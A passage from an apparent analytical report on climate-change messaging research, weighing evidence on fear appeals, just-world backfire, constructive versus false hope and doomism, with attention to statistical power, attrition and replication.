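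| Outcome (percentage points above the control group) | Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | Threat, injustice and efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy | 10 | 6 |
| Political advocacy | 6 | 4 |
| Financial advocacy | 6 | 4 |
| Commitments to fly less and eat less beef | 5 | 1 (not significant) |
| Wrote any letter to a representative | 2 (not significant) | 4 |
| Wrote a letter in favour of climate action | 5 | 4 |
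| Donation, as a share of the maximum | 7 | 5 |

The threatening message therefore worked on all three kinds of advocacy and on both real behaviours. Yet in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), Vlasceanu said that many people, herself included, had long assumed that you need to scare people into action, "But it doesn't work" for collective outcomes. That claim is broader than her results support. One frightening message did better than nothing and, on public advocacy, worse than the best of the 17 tested. The gaps on political and financial advocacy were only about two points, which could be chance.

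The experiment does not isolate fear either. No group saw the threat without the reassurance about collective action, or the same reassurance without the threat, so the fear may have helped the message or weakened it. The newspaper also cites the failure of a message about America's historical responsibility for emissions, but that message was meant to produce guilt.

### How far to trust the numbers

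Only about two-thirds of the participants finished the outcome questions. The control group lost 39 percent of its participants, perhaps because they were bored by its four-minute video about knots, while the winning message's group lost 27 percent. This difference could bias the comparison, because people who finish a climate survey may be keener on climate action than people who give up.

Goldwert and Vlasceanu also ran an analysis that adjusted for age, party and other characteristics, so it included only people who gave those details at the end of the survey. In that analysis, the winning message raised public advocacy by 7 points instead of 10 and political advocacy by 3 instead of 6, while its effect on financial advocacy stayed at 6. The threatening message still raised public and financial advocacy, but its effect on political advocacy fell from 4 points to 1 and was no longer significant.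 The smaller figures seem a safer basis for planning.

Acting was also unusually easy, because the participants were paid, they were already at a keyboard, and the researchers delivered their messages. In the control group, 41 percent wrote to their representative, whereas Feldman and Hart cite a survey from around 2014 in which only about one American in ten had ever contacted an official about global warming. In the same group, 65 percent committed to attending a climate march, surely many more than would turn up.

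The study provides almost no evidence about how long the effects lasted. When Goldwert and Vlasceanu contacted participants again after two weeks, only a quarter replied, and no message group differed detectably from the control group. Effects of this kind usually fade, and the researchers calculated that after the expected fading they had only a 6 to 62 percent chance of detecting even their strongest effect. The effects may have vanished, or they may have become too weak for such a small follow-up to detect.

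### What made the winning message work

In the winning exercise, participants took a kind of short quiz on whether sharing a video, writing to an official, donating and marching help to fight climate change. Whatever they answered, they then read that the action does help. One example was the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign described in the exercise as having advanced policy through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Participants also read that 80 percent of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, although many people assume only 60 percent do. Finally, they recalled or imagined making a friend through climate action, and read that taking part would make them happier.

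The researchers later measured the four actions in the quiz, among others. The threatening message mentioned collective action only in general terms. Part of the winning message's lead may therefore come from recommending the specific actions participants were about to be offered, and a campaign would get this advantage only if it asked for something equally specific.

Goldwert and Vlasceanu tried to determine whether efficacy beliefs or emotions explained the effect. In their statistical analysis, efficacy beliefs accounted for much of it, and belief in one's own efficacy accounted for the largest share of the gain in public advocacy. But participants rated these beliefs after they had written letters and made donations, and someone who has just written a letter has a motive to think that letters work.

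A supplementary experiment with 1,986 new participants is more informative because it separated the parts of the message. One group read only about efficacy, another thought only about the emotional benefits, a third did both, and a fourth did both plus the writing task. The remaining group watched the knot video.

Both parts together raised intention to attend a climate march by about 8 points. Each part alone raised it by only about 2 points, which was not significant. For leaving a bank that funds fossil fuels, efficacy alone raised intentions by 4 points and the combination raised them by 8. The writing task added nothing. With about 400 people per group, the study could have missed small effects of the separate parts, and it measured only intentions. Still, the result fits the free-rider problem well. Efficacy gives people a reason to think the group can succeed, and friendship and enjoyment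 are rewards they get only by turning up.

The main experiment also included a rough test of personal against collective framing. In one exercise, participants read how an individual's actions can spread to other people, companies and politicians. In another, they watched a talk arguing that the oil company BP had popularised the carbon footprint to shift blame onto ordinary people, and that organising is the better answer. The exercise on individual influence raised public, political and financial advocacy by 5, 2 and 3 points, and the talk raised them by 4, 3 and 2. Telling people that collective action matters more was therefore no better than telling them that their own actions spread. The talk didn't make people noticeably less willing to commit to lifestyle changes, though it is reasonable to worry that such talks would.

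### Writing the request

These results suggest that a request should name an action, name a group that can deliver the result, and give evidence that the group has succeeded before. "Together we can stop climate change" does none of these. A better request, invented for illustration, is: "Write to your state representative before the vote on 12 May and ask her to support the home-insulation bill. The tenants' union will deliver the letters by hand. Last year it delivered 4,000 letters about a bill on heating, and two legislators who had opposed that bill said the letters changed their minds."

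Naming the action lets readers judge whether they can do it, and the union's involvement makes each letter one of thousands. The two changed votes are the most persuasive part, because they link the letters to the result. Many claims of success lack that link. Goldwert and colleagues, for example, cite a finding that over a quarter of the fossil-fuel projects that met social resistance were cancelled, suspended or delayed. Some of those projects would have failed anyway, so a sceptical reader will want to know how often projects fail without protests.

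The supplementary experiment supports adding what participants get out of the action, such as an evening of letter-writing with neighbours. The most important request should come first, because when Goldwert and colleagues showed the possible actions in random order, people did less the later an action appeared. No experiment has varied the name of the action, the group and the record of success one at a time, so the recommendation to combine them all is an inference from messages that contained several of them at once.

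The claim that an action works also has to be true, and these experiments can't show whether it is. Goldwert and colleagues measured whether people wrote letters, not whether the letters changed a vote. In the winning exercise, participants who doubted that sharing a video helps fight climate change saw the word "Wrong!" before reading an argument that it does. Whether sharing helps is debatable, and the exercise might have increased sharing just as much if it didn't. Vlasceanu told the Stanford Daily that her next question is what else has to happen for collective action to make progress on climate.

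If the claim is false, the people who believe it waste effort they could have put into something else. Some will eventually notice, and they may then distrust the organisation that misled them or decide that nothing works, which is the hopelessness that Mann warns about. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show how common these reactions are.

A claim made in good faith can go out of date. Congress ended or cut back many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits in 2025. The power-plant rule in Feldman and Hart's articles never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the EPA later repealed it. It is safer to say what a campaign has already achieved and to be open about the odds of the next one. A request can be worthwhile even when the odds are poor. The imaginary campaign for a climate law improved the law's chances by only ten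 percentage points, but that still meant an expected cut of 500 tonnes a year for each person who joined.

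## Whether dire messages make people doubt the science

A frightening message can also fail by making readers doubt that the danger exists. Someone who decides that climate scientists are exaggerating has little reason to fly less or join a campaign. In *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, a Scientific American article, Kaplan reports that Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, noticed as a pollster that many dire messages seemed counterproductive. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, offered an explanation in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), which is now one of the most cited arguments against alarming messages.

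### The just-world argument

The argument starts from the belief in a just world, which *Subjective Well-Being From a Just-World Perspective* describes as a basic need to think that people get what they deserve. Some people hold this belief more strongly than others. It reduces anxiety by making life seem orderly and predictable, so people protect it when they encounter an injustice, for instance by playing the injustice down.

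Climate warnings often present children, who did nothing to cause global warming, as the main victims. A reader who believes that the world is fair can't easily also believe that innocent children will suffer this way. She has relied on her belief in fairness all her life, so it is easier to decide that the warning is wrong than to give up that belief. Once she doubts that the planet is warming, she is also less willing to cut her emissions.

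If this is right, dire messages should cause the most doubt among people who strongly believe the world is just. A message that also offers a solution should cause less doubt, because a reader who thinks people can still protect the children can accept the science and still believe the world is just.

The step from discomfort to doubt is weak, because people can defend a belief in justice in other ways. They can try to prevent the injustice. They can also blame the victims, which *Correlates of climate change skepticism* (Leka and Furnham, 2024) describes as a common response to other people's misfortunes. A reader might also doubt a lurid article because it sounds exaggerated, whatever she thinks about justice.

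### The two Berkeley experiments

Feinberg and Willer first asked 97 Berkeley undergraduates about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* quotes one statement from the just-world scale, "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." Each student then read a newspaper-style article that opened with findings from the United Nations' climate panel. Half the students read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce emissions.

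Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism and the hopeful ending reduced it. Accounts of the effect on other students differ slightly. Jarrett (2011), in *Apocalyptic climate change warnings can be counter-productive*, writes that the hopeful ending reduced scepticism whatever students believed about justice, but Willer's own later summary mentions an effect only on strong believers.

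Because one ending added horrors and the other added remedies, the students who became more sceptical may have been reacting to the lack of a remedy, which Witte's model would also predict. No group read an article on another subject, so the experiment can't show that the apocalyptic article did worse than no message.

For the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people online and asked them to unscramble sentences. Half of them got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to temporarily strengthen their belief in a just world. Everyone then watched two short videos by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity. In one, a train speeds towards a small girl. In the other, anxious children imitate a ticking clock and describe the devastation to come. Kaplan reports that those who had unscrambled the just-world sentences were 29 percent more sceptical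 afterwards than the others and 21 percent less willing to reduce their carbon footprints.

The 29 percent is a relative difference on a six-point scale, where 1 meant the evidence for warming was very solid and 6 meant it was not at all solid. If the comparison group had averaged 2.0, for example, the just-world group would have averaged about 2.6, and both would still have leaned towards believing in global warming.

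All 45 people saw the videos, so the experiment compared two sets of sentences, not a dire message with a calm one. Accounts also differ on what the comparison group unscrambled. Kaplan describes sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail", while Jarrett describes sentences unrelated to justice. If Kaplan is right, part of the gap could have arisen because sentences about injustice made the comparison group less sceptical.

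### What 45 people can show

Lehr's rule of 16 / d² people per group also implies that the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect with n people per group is 4 / √n. With 45 people in two groups of 22 or 23, the second experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.84 or more, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. If the true effect was 0.29, the experiment had about a 16 percent chance of finding it.

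A significant result from such a small experiment is also likely to be an overestimate. With 45 people, a difference has to reach about d = 0.6 to be statistically significant. So if the true effect was 0.3, Feinberg and Willer could have found a significant result only if chance made the effect look at least twice as large.

The first experiment had more people, but to show that just-world beliefs matter, it had to compare the effect of the article's ending on strong believers with its effect on everyone else. A difference between two effects is harder to measure than either effect alone, so the 4 in the formula rises to about 5.7 (4 × √2). If half of the students count as strong believers, each combination of belief and ending had only about 24 students. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only a difference of about 5.7 / √24, or d = 1.15, or larger.

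### The attempts to replicate it

Feinberg and Willer later described their original studies as underpowered in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), written with Adina Abeles and Jan Voelkel. They proposed several replications with 6,860 people in total, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments. Some would repeat the original procedure, and others would test the same idea in a different way. The abstract gives no results, so people who cite it as a failed replication are mistaken.

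Willer and Voelkel then took part in a wider test of the best-known climate messages. Willer described it as an audit of the published literature in *How to talk about climate change across political divides*, from the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) began with five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants in total, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuade people.

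The dire message may have been one of the three messages, since Voelkel, Abeles and Willer worked on both projects, but the abstract doesn't name them. The five studies had fewer than half the participants that the 2021 plan called for, so they can't be all the planned research. Even if the dire message was among the three, limited evidence of persuasion would not show whether it made anyone more sceptical. The evidence for the just-world finding therefore still comes mainly from 142 people.

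Related evidence gives the argument little support. Leka and Furnham gave 502 European adults a questionnaire that measured four kinds of belief about climate change. People with stronger just-world beliefs were slightly more sceptical on three of them, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.21, so just-world belief accounted for at most about 4 percent of the differences in people's scepticism. Once Leka and Furnham took politics, education and personality into account, just-world belief no longer significantly predicted any of the four. Nobody in the survey read a dire message, so it doesn't test the argument directly, but it does suggest that people's politics predict scepticism much better than their just-world beliefs do.

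A related theory has also run into problems. It holds that people who want to see their society as legitimate deny environmental problems, because admitting them would mean accepting that the system is flawed. Feygina and colleagues reported in 2010 that presenting environmental action as patriotic removed this resistance. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* later reported a replication that only partly supported this finding.

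The threatening message in the megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues also stressed the suffering of innocent people, yet it increased advocacy, so dwelling on innocent victims does not necessarily put people off. The message offered collective action as a remedy, which makes the result compatible with the just-world argument's prediction that threatening messages do little harm when they offer a solution.

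### Sceptics who read climate news

If dire messages make people doubt the science, those who already doubt it seem the most likely to react badly. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict how American climate sceptics would respond to ordinary news articles, then tested the predictions.

Researchers chose 60 articles from a large news archive that earlier participants had rated as the most likely to persuade an opponent of climate action. Nearly 800 people then predicted how the articles would affect different kinds of reader. Climate advocates expected almost no effect on sceptics (−0.04 standard deviations), but sceptics expected the articles to make people like themselves more opposed (−0.52).

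Tohidi and colleagues then recruited 1,000 sceptics and analysed the answers of 935. Two-thirds read one of the 60 climate articles, and the rest read about an unrelated subject, such as space exploration. The climate articles raised sceptics' concern about climate change by 0.23 standard deviations. Even the 35 articles that both sceptics and advocates had expected to backfire had a positive effect. The sceptics were clearly wrong about the direction of the effect, but the predicted and actual sizes can't be compared directly, because one is measured against the spread of people's predictions and the other against the spread of sceptics' attitudes.

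The advocates' pessimism was more accurate about everything except concern. On average, the articles didn't change sceptics' support for climate policies, their intentions to act or how they divided a bonus between organisations for and against climate action. Weak sceptics did become more supportive of policies. Strong sceptics became only a little more concerned, and their overall attitudes did not change.

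This is good evidence that sceptics can read about climate change without becoming more sceptical, but weaker evidence about dire messages, because the articles were mostly unemotional. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a strong emotional reaction may have made it easier for readers to change their minds. A frightening message, such as a video of a train bearing down on a child, might not have worked as well.

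### Resistance to being told what to do

People may also reject a message because they resent being pushed. Psychologists use the term reactance for the anger and counter-arguing that people produce when they feel their freedom to choose is being threatened. Unlike the just-world reaction, reactance is a response to pressure. A cheerful leaflet that orders people to give up meat might provoke a lot of it, while a bleak article about dying coral that asks nothing of its readers doesn't threaten their freedom.

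Dire climate messages often contain both bad news and demands, so when people respond with hostility, we can't tell which of the two caused it. The meta-analysis of reactance described earlier found that messages stressing losses provoked no more reactance than messages stressing gains. If the same is true of climate messages, campaigners who worry about angering people should tone down the demands before they tone down the bad news.

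The nearest evidence from climate messages is Tohidi and colleagues' measurement of readers' emotions. Strong sceptics who read a climate article reported slightly more negative emotion than those who read an unrelated one (0.17 standard deviations, which could be due to chance), while weak sceptics showed no change. The study measured general mood, so it can't distinguish resentment at being pushed from discomfort at unwelcome news.

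A threatening message can also have no effect. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated their 2018 experiment, in which a threatening climate message had made young adults more worried about the risks and more willing to become activists. Neither effect appeared in the repeat experiment.

### How often backfire happens, and to whom

Backfire seems to be rare in audiences as a whole. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired on average, though few of their samples concerned the environment. In the main experiment by Voelkel and colleagues, persuasiveness differed little between Democrats and Republicans. After an experiment on several climate interventions, two critics warned that such interventions might harden climate deniers. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair (2025) checked for this by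 adding back participants whom the original analysis had excluded for their beliefs about climate change. Sinclair found no backfire, but few of these participants were deniers.

The clearest exception is the 63-country study, in which a message of doom reduced sceptics' support for climate policy and reduced tree planting overall, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). That result deserves more weight than the Berkeley experiments because the study was much larger. It also suggests that any harm may appear in what people support or do, even if they don't become more doubtful about the science.

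A rise in average concern can hide a fall among sceptics. Suppose that nine-tenths of an audience become 3 points more concerned on a 100-point scale, while the remaining tenth, all committed sceptics, become 6 points less concerned. Average concern still rises by 2.1 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the sceptics' fall is an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 180 sceptics per group to have a good chance of detecting it. Recruiting that many from the general public would take about 1,800 people per group, so most experiments that report no backfire were too small to reliably detect one of this kind.

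Dire messages probably seldom make the general public doubt climate science, and any backfire is most likely among committed sceptics. How much this matters depends on who will see the message. Keith Gaby, of the Environmental Defense Fund, defended the train video to Kaplan by saying that strong messages help to activate people who already agree. He said the charity would certainly consider the Berkeley findings if it were running a $50 million campaign to change sceptics' minds. His argument is reasonable for an email to the charity's members, but a video that anyone can share will also reach people it wasn't made for.

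## How much hope to offer, and of what kind

Communicators who worry that a dire message will put readers off often try to make it more hopeful. They can add a reason for hope to the warning or replace the warning with good news. These are different choices, because readers can feel hope and fear at the same time.

A woman waiting for a biopsy result can be hopeful and frightened at once, and she would feel neither if she knew the lump was harmless. *Neither hope nor fear*, a paper on conservation messages, distinguishes hope from optimism because hope requires an uncertain future. The opposite of fear is feeling safe, so a message can raise hope and fear together, or it can calm people without making them more hopeful.

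The advice to "give people hope" also doesn't specify what they should be hopeful about. One reader may be hopeful because voters are organising, and another because she thinks scientists have exaggerated the danger. Both would tell a pollster they feel hopeful, but only the first has a reason to join a campaign.

### Constructive and false hope

Constructive hope comes from believing that one's own or other people's actions can improve the outcome, while false hope comes from denying the problem or expecting it to solve itself.

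In 2012, the Swedish researcher Maria Ojala measured constructive hope and hope based on denial among 723 teenagers and 381 young adults. She defined hope as what people think and feel when a good outcome seems within reach, according to *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary by NAAEE, an association of environmental educators. In both groups, young people with more constructive hope reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, even after Ojala accounted for their values, knowledge, gender and social influences. Those whose hope rested on denial reported less, and among the teenagers this link was still clear after the same adjustments. Terra Daily's *Tom Rivett-Carnac describes stubborn optimism as grit* (2026) quotes Ojala as saying that hope can motivate people "if one controls for denial".

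Marlon and colleagues (2019) extended the distinction to doubt, in research that Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes. In December 2013 they surveyed 1,310 American adults, excluding anyone very sure that global warming was not happening. Respondents rated 21 statements, which fell into four groups. The table paraphrases one statement from each group and shows how strongly each belief predicted support for climate policies and willingness to take political action, such as signing a petition.

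| Belief | Example of a statement | Policy support | Political action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | We needn't worry, because nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't affect the climate, because nobody can fight Mother Nature | −0.25 | −0.29 |

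The coefficients are in standard deviations, so someone one standard deviation above average in constructive hope, and average in the other three beliefs, would score about 0.20 standard deviations above average on policy support. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is 4 points.

Constructive hope and false hope were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). False hope correlated strongly with fatalistic doubt (0.64), which makes sense because both rest on the belief that people don't control the climate. Constructive hope predicted political action more strongly among people with more constructive doubt. The people most willing to take political action tended to think both that humanity could solve the problem and that it wasn't yet doing enough.

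### What the surveys can't show

Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, in *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), pooled 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change, including Ojala's and Marlon's. Engagement covered behaviour, intentions, policy support and seeking information. It correlated at −0.40 with hope based on denial, 0.40 with hope about taking action, and only 0.13 with hope about climate change in general. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences in people's engagement, so asking people how hopeful they are about the climate is a very poor way to predict what they will do.

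The correlations don't show that giving people constructive hope would make them act. All the purely correlational studies in the pool measured hope and engagement only once, at the same time, so acting may have made people hopeful. Marlon and colleagues cite interviews at a climate march in which some participants said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many others had come. A third factor, such as having politically active friends, could also produce both the hope and the action.

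Another problem with the false hope result is that the statements used to measure it began by saying that we don't need to worry. Anyone who agrees with that will probably see little need for a carbon tax, so the negative correlation partly reflects the wording. Someone who hopes better batteries will solve the problem, and votes for politicians who fund battery research, has no good way to answer a statement that we don't need to worry because technology will solve it. The surveys are good evidence that different hopes accompany different behaviour, but weak evidence that hope in technology makes people passive.

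### When good news lowers motivation

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested whether such news would motivate people. They gave 431 American adults an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions.

People who read the optimistic message felt less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, and were less motivated to help reduce emissions. The optimistic message removed some of the distress that might have led people to act, but it didn't strengthen their belief that they could make a difference, as Hornsey and Fielding had thought it might. In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding had found that negative emotions were strongly related to motivation and hopeful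 ones only weakly.

Their reported difference is between the optimistic and pessimistic messages, so it doesn't show that good news was worse than no message, although the result is often described as hope backfiring. The bad news may have motivated people instead. The explanation by distress is less certain than the difference itself, because the experiment varied the news and not the distress. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with 1,654 people, those who felt more relaxed about the future supported climate policies less. This fits the distress explanation, but it is again a correlation, and people who think the problem is minor would be both relaxed and opposed to expensive policies.

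People who became complacent also misread the news. If emissions stay level at 40 billion tonnes a year, the world still adds that much every year and keeps warming. The pause in emissions growth also ended within a few years.

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier advice to mention a campaign's past successes, but the difference may lie in the kind of good news. Readers who hear that emissions have levelled off don't learn who achieved it, and may conclude that the work is going well without them. If they hear instead that letters changed two legislators' votes, they learn that people like them made a difference and may infer that more letters could change more votes. No experiment described here compares these two kinds of news directly, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

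### What happens when researchers try to raise hope

In 24 of the studies that Geiger and colleagues pooled, researchers tried to make people more hopeful and then measured their engagement. The average effect was d = 0.08, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.17. That is about 1.6 points on the 100-point scale. By Lehr's rule, an experiment would need 2,500 people per group to detect it reliably.

The effect varied with the kind of message:

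- Messages suggesting that society can solve the problem, the commonest kind, had an effect of 0.05, which was not significant.
- Messages suggesting that the reader can contribute had an effect of 0.18, also not significant. Both of the messages in this category came from one experiment, Feldman and Hart's test of articles about the EPA.
- Longer experiences, such as a training programme or a simulated climate negotiation, had an effect of 0.49. But the two studies had no control groups and simply compared participants before and after.

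The messages may have had little effect on engagement because they raised hope only slightly, by an average of d = 0.31. If hope caused engagement as strongly as the overall correlation of 0.18 suggests, that rise would increase engagement by 0.31 × 0.18, or about 0.06, which is close to the 0.08 that the experiments found. If so, a message that raised hope more would work better.

Another comparison gives reason to doubt that hope makes these messages work. If it did, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. Geiger and colleagues found this relationship, but it disappeared when they removed a single unusual study. They suggest that some messages may increase people's sense of efficacy, which produces both the hope and the action. A writer who follows this account would concentrate on showing that the action works and let readers' hope follow.

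Martijn van Zomeren, whose 2010 experiment on group efficacy appears earlier in this report, reached a similar conclusion about hope itself. In the University of Groningen's *Does it help to hope for a better world?*, he reports that more hope made people feel a little better but did not make them more willing to demonstrate, sign petitions or take shorter showers. The Mindwise blog post *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?* adds that hoping for change can make people see possibilities that don't exist.

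Feeling better may still matter in the long run, because campaigners who find the subject unbearable may give up. The experiments are poor evidence on this, because 21 of the 24 measured engagement immediately after the message. Few studies in the wider pool recruited activists, the people who most need something to keep them going.

### Hopeful messages against frightening ones

Studies that directly compare hope with fear have had mixed results. *Fear emotion reduces reported mitigation behavior in adolescents* compared a climate lecture alone with lessons that added hopeful or frightening video clips. Students in the fear group later reported doing less to cut emissions than students who had only the lecture. The hopeful clips made no significant difference to behaviour, and students who saw them learned less. The lecture alone was the best choice here, which a comparison of only hope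 and fear would not have shown.

Yu, Finkler and Davis (2026) found in *Hope or fear* that hopeful appeals promoted snow leopard conservation more than frightening ones did. This may not carry over to climate change, because the extinction of snow leopards doesn't threaten the reader, and fear appeals change behaviour more reliably when they stress the reader's own susceptibility.

A message can also use both hope and fear. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Armbruster and colleagues varied whether a message to Canadian university students included information about efficacy, and whether it described the losses from inaction or the benefits of action. The message that combined efficacy with losses was the most persuasive, as Witte's model would predict, even though the one that combined efficacy with benefits made students more hopeful.

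Velautham and Ranney (2026), in *Using Statistics to Increase Both Hope About Solving Climate Change*, tried to raise both hope and concern with the same material. They recruited Americans online in early 2021 and analysed 226 responses. Each participant read about one remedy (electricity from sustainable sources, energy efficiency or eating less meat) and guessed five statistics about how much it helps or how widely people have adopted it. After each guess, the participant saw the true number and rated how surprising it was.

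Afterwards, participants were more hopeful that humanity could deal with climate change, more accepting that global warming is real, and more concerned about it. Information about solutions did not make them complacent, although Hornsey and Fielding's results might suggest it would. One possible reason is that when people see a figure for how much a remedy could achieve, they also remember why they need it.

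The evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison with a control group would be, because everyone received statistics about a remedy. Participants also answered the same questions before and after, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Velautham and Ranney measured beliefs and feelings but not action, so their result shows that hope and concern can rise together, but not whether the combination leads people to act.

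### Worry, fear and hope in many countries

In a 2024 study described by Terra Daily, Ojala and Jala Rizeq questioned 277 young people in Sweden and 134 in Qatar. Worry correlated with climate-friendly behaviour in both countries (0.57 in Sweden and 0.36 in Qatar). Hope had a correlation of 0.29 with behaviour in Qatar, but predicted it only among people who were already very worried. In Sweden, hope had no significant relationship with behaviour, though hopeful participants were more satisfied with their lives. The study measured each emotion with a single question, and neither sample was representative, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

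The 63-country project by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues included an analysis of the emotions participants felt. One group read what Vlasceanu and colleagues call a "doom and gloom" message, saying that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The wording closely follows the opening of the Wallace-Wells article that Mann criticized. Participants rated eight emotions about climate change before and after reading the message: anger, anxiety, depression, fear, guilt, helplessness, hope and indifference.

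Spampatti and Doell (2025), in *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, analysed the answers of the 5,167 people in this group, following a preregistered plan. Anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt all rose after the message. People with higher combined scores on these emotions believed more strongly in climate change, supported climate policies more, were more willing to share a post about the subject and put more effort into an online task that benefited the environment.

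Spampatti and Doell did not ask about worry, so anxiety and fear are the nearest equivalents. Their main comparison combined hope with indifference into a score they call "optimistic indifference", and higher scores went with weaker belief and less effort. Indifference seems to have been mainly responsible, so the result is not evidence that hope in general makes people passive. It fits the distinction between kinds of hope, because someone who feels both hopeful and indifferent probably has the false kind.

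Everyone in the analysis read the same message, and the people it upset most may have already cared most, so the result does not show that communicators should make people as distressed as possible. Suppose half of an audience cares about the climate and would complete six pages of a tedious task to get trees planted, while the other half would complete two. A doom message distresses the first half and cuts their effort to five pages, but does not affect the second half. The distressed half still does more, five pages against two, although the message has lowered the average from 4 pages to 3.5. Something like this may have happened in the 63-country project, where the doom message reduced tree planting overall.

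Hope also seems to matter more for some outcomes than for others. Researchers at Aarhus University asked 30,284 people in 30 countries how they felt about climate change. Worry stood out among the answers, but more hopeful people were more inclined to support new technological interventions in the climate, according to Aarhus BSS's *Global hope and worry about the climate*. This hope may be constructive if people want governments to fund the technology, but false if they expect the technology to make cutting emissions unnecessary.

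### Rewriting a hopeful sentence

A few words often determine which of the two kinds of hope a message encourages. In the sentence "Solar power gets cheaper every year, so clean energy will soon solve climate change," the first half is good news that could support either kind. The second half leads to false hope because it implies that falling prices will solve the problem whatever the reader does.

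A version that offers constructive hope, with invented details, might read: "Solar power is now cheap enough to replace the coal plant at Millbrook, but the plant will run until 2040 unless the county votes to close it. Two neighbouring counties closed theirs after residents spoke at the hearings. Our hearing is on 9 June."

The new version keeps the good news about prices, and the word "unless" adds constructive doubt by making clear that the good outcome might not happen. The neighbouring counties give readers a reason to think that speaking at a hearing works, and with the date they know when they can do it. If the rest of the leaflet hasn't explained what the plant does to the climate and to people's lungs, the writer should add that, because hope without concern gives readers little reason to attend.

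Examples of other people acting also offer a kind of hope that comes naturally to the public. In April 2013, Marlon and colleagues asked Americans who accepted that global warming was happening what, if anything, made them hopeful that people could reduce it. Of those who answered, 16 percent mentioned people making an effort and 15 percent mentioned growing awareness, compared with 10 percent who mentioned science or technology. The most common answer, from 17 percent, was that nothing made them hopeful. Those respondents may not believe a general claim that people will act, but they can check a specific example, such as a coal plant closing in the next county.

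## Whether to say that it may be too late

People can hope only while the outcome is uncertain, so communicators face their hardest choice when the news makes catastrophe look certain. Some writers think honesty now requires telling people that catastrophe is coming. Others call this doomism and think it does as much damage as denial.

### Three claims that share a name

People apply the word "doomism" to three different claims:

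- The worst case is possible.
- Catastrophe is likely.
- Nothing can now prevent catastrophe.

Only the claim that nothing can prevent a disaster removes the reason to act, because that reason depends on how much difference an action makes. A campaign that lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points is worth as much if the chance falls from 90 percent to 85 as if it falls from 10 percent to 5.

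The claims also differ in accuracy. The claim that very bad outcomes are possible is well supported, and the climate scientist Daniel Swain points out that the future is more likely to be worse than expected than better. Whether catastrophe is likely depends on what counts as one. Three degrees of warming would kill many people and could reasonably be called a catastrophe. But RealClimate (2019) quotes the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who put the end of the world among the two least likely outcomes, along with warming turning out to be good for us.

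"Nothing can prevent it" is false as a general claim about warming, because cutting emissions reduces warming no matter when it is done. Christopher Colose, a NASA researcher, advises thinking of future warming as rising smoothly with total carbon emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate panel, estimated in 2021 that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 degrees. A year's emissions of 40 billion tonnes therefore add about 0.018 degrees, and ten such years add about 0.18.

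It can still be too late for particular things. Some coral reefs and glaciers won't survive the warming that has already happened, and a writer can say so without being a doomist. Much of the quarrel arises because writers say "too late" without saying what it is too late for.

### The quarrel over "The Uninhabitable Earth"

Mann criticized Wallace-Wells's article "The Uninhabitable Earth", which New York magazine published in July 2017. Wallace-Wells was claiming that the worst case is possible. In Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, a defence of the article, he explains that he wanted to show "what lies beyond the median projected outcome", because people treat about two degrees of warming as the worst that could happen.

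Scientists who reviewed the article mostly complained that readers would come away believing something stronger. In Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017), Swain wrote that the article describes some dire consequences accurately but not their likelihood. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office called the idea of an uninhabitable Earth on anything like the article's timescale "pure hyperbole". David Archer of the University of Chicago found errors but thought its overall message was fair. Pierre Friedlingstein worried that the article was so easy to prove wrong that people could use it to suggest the whole problem is exaggerated. That would damage climate scientists' credibility even if no reader despaired.

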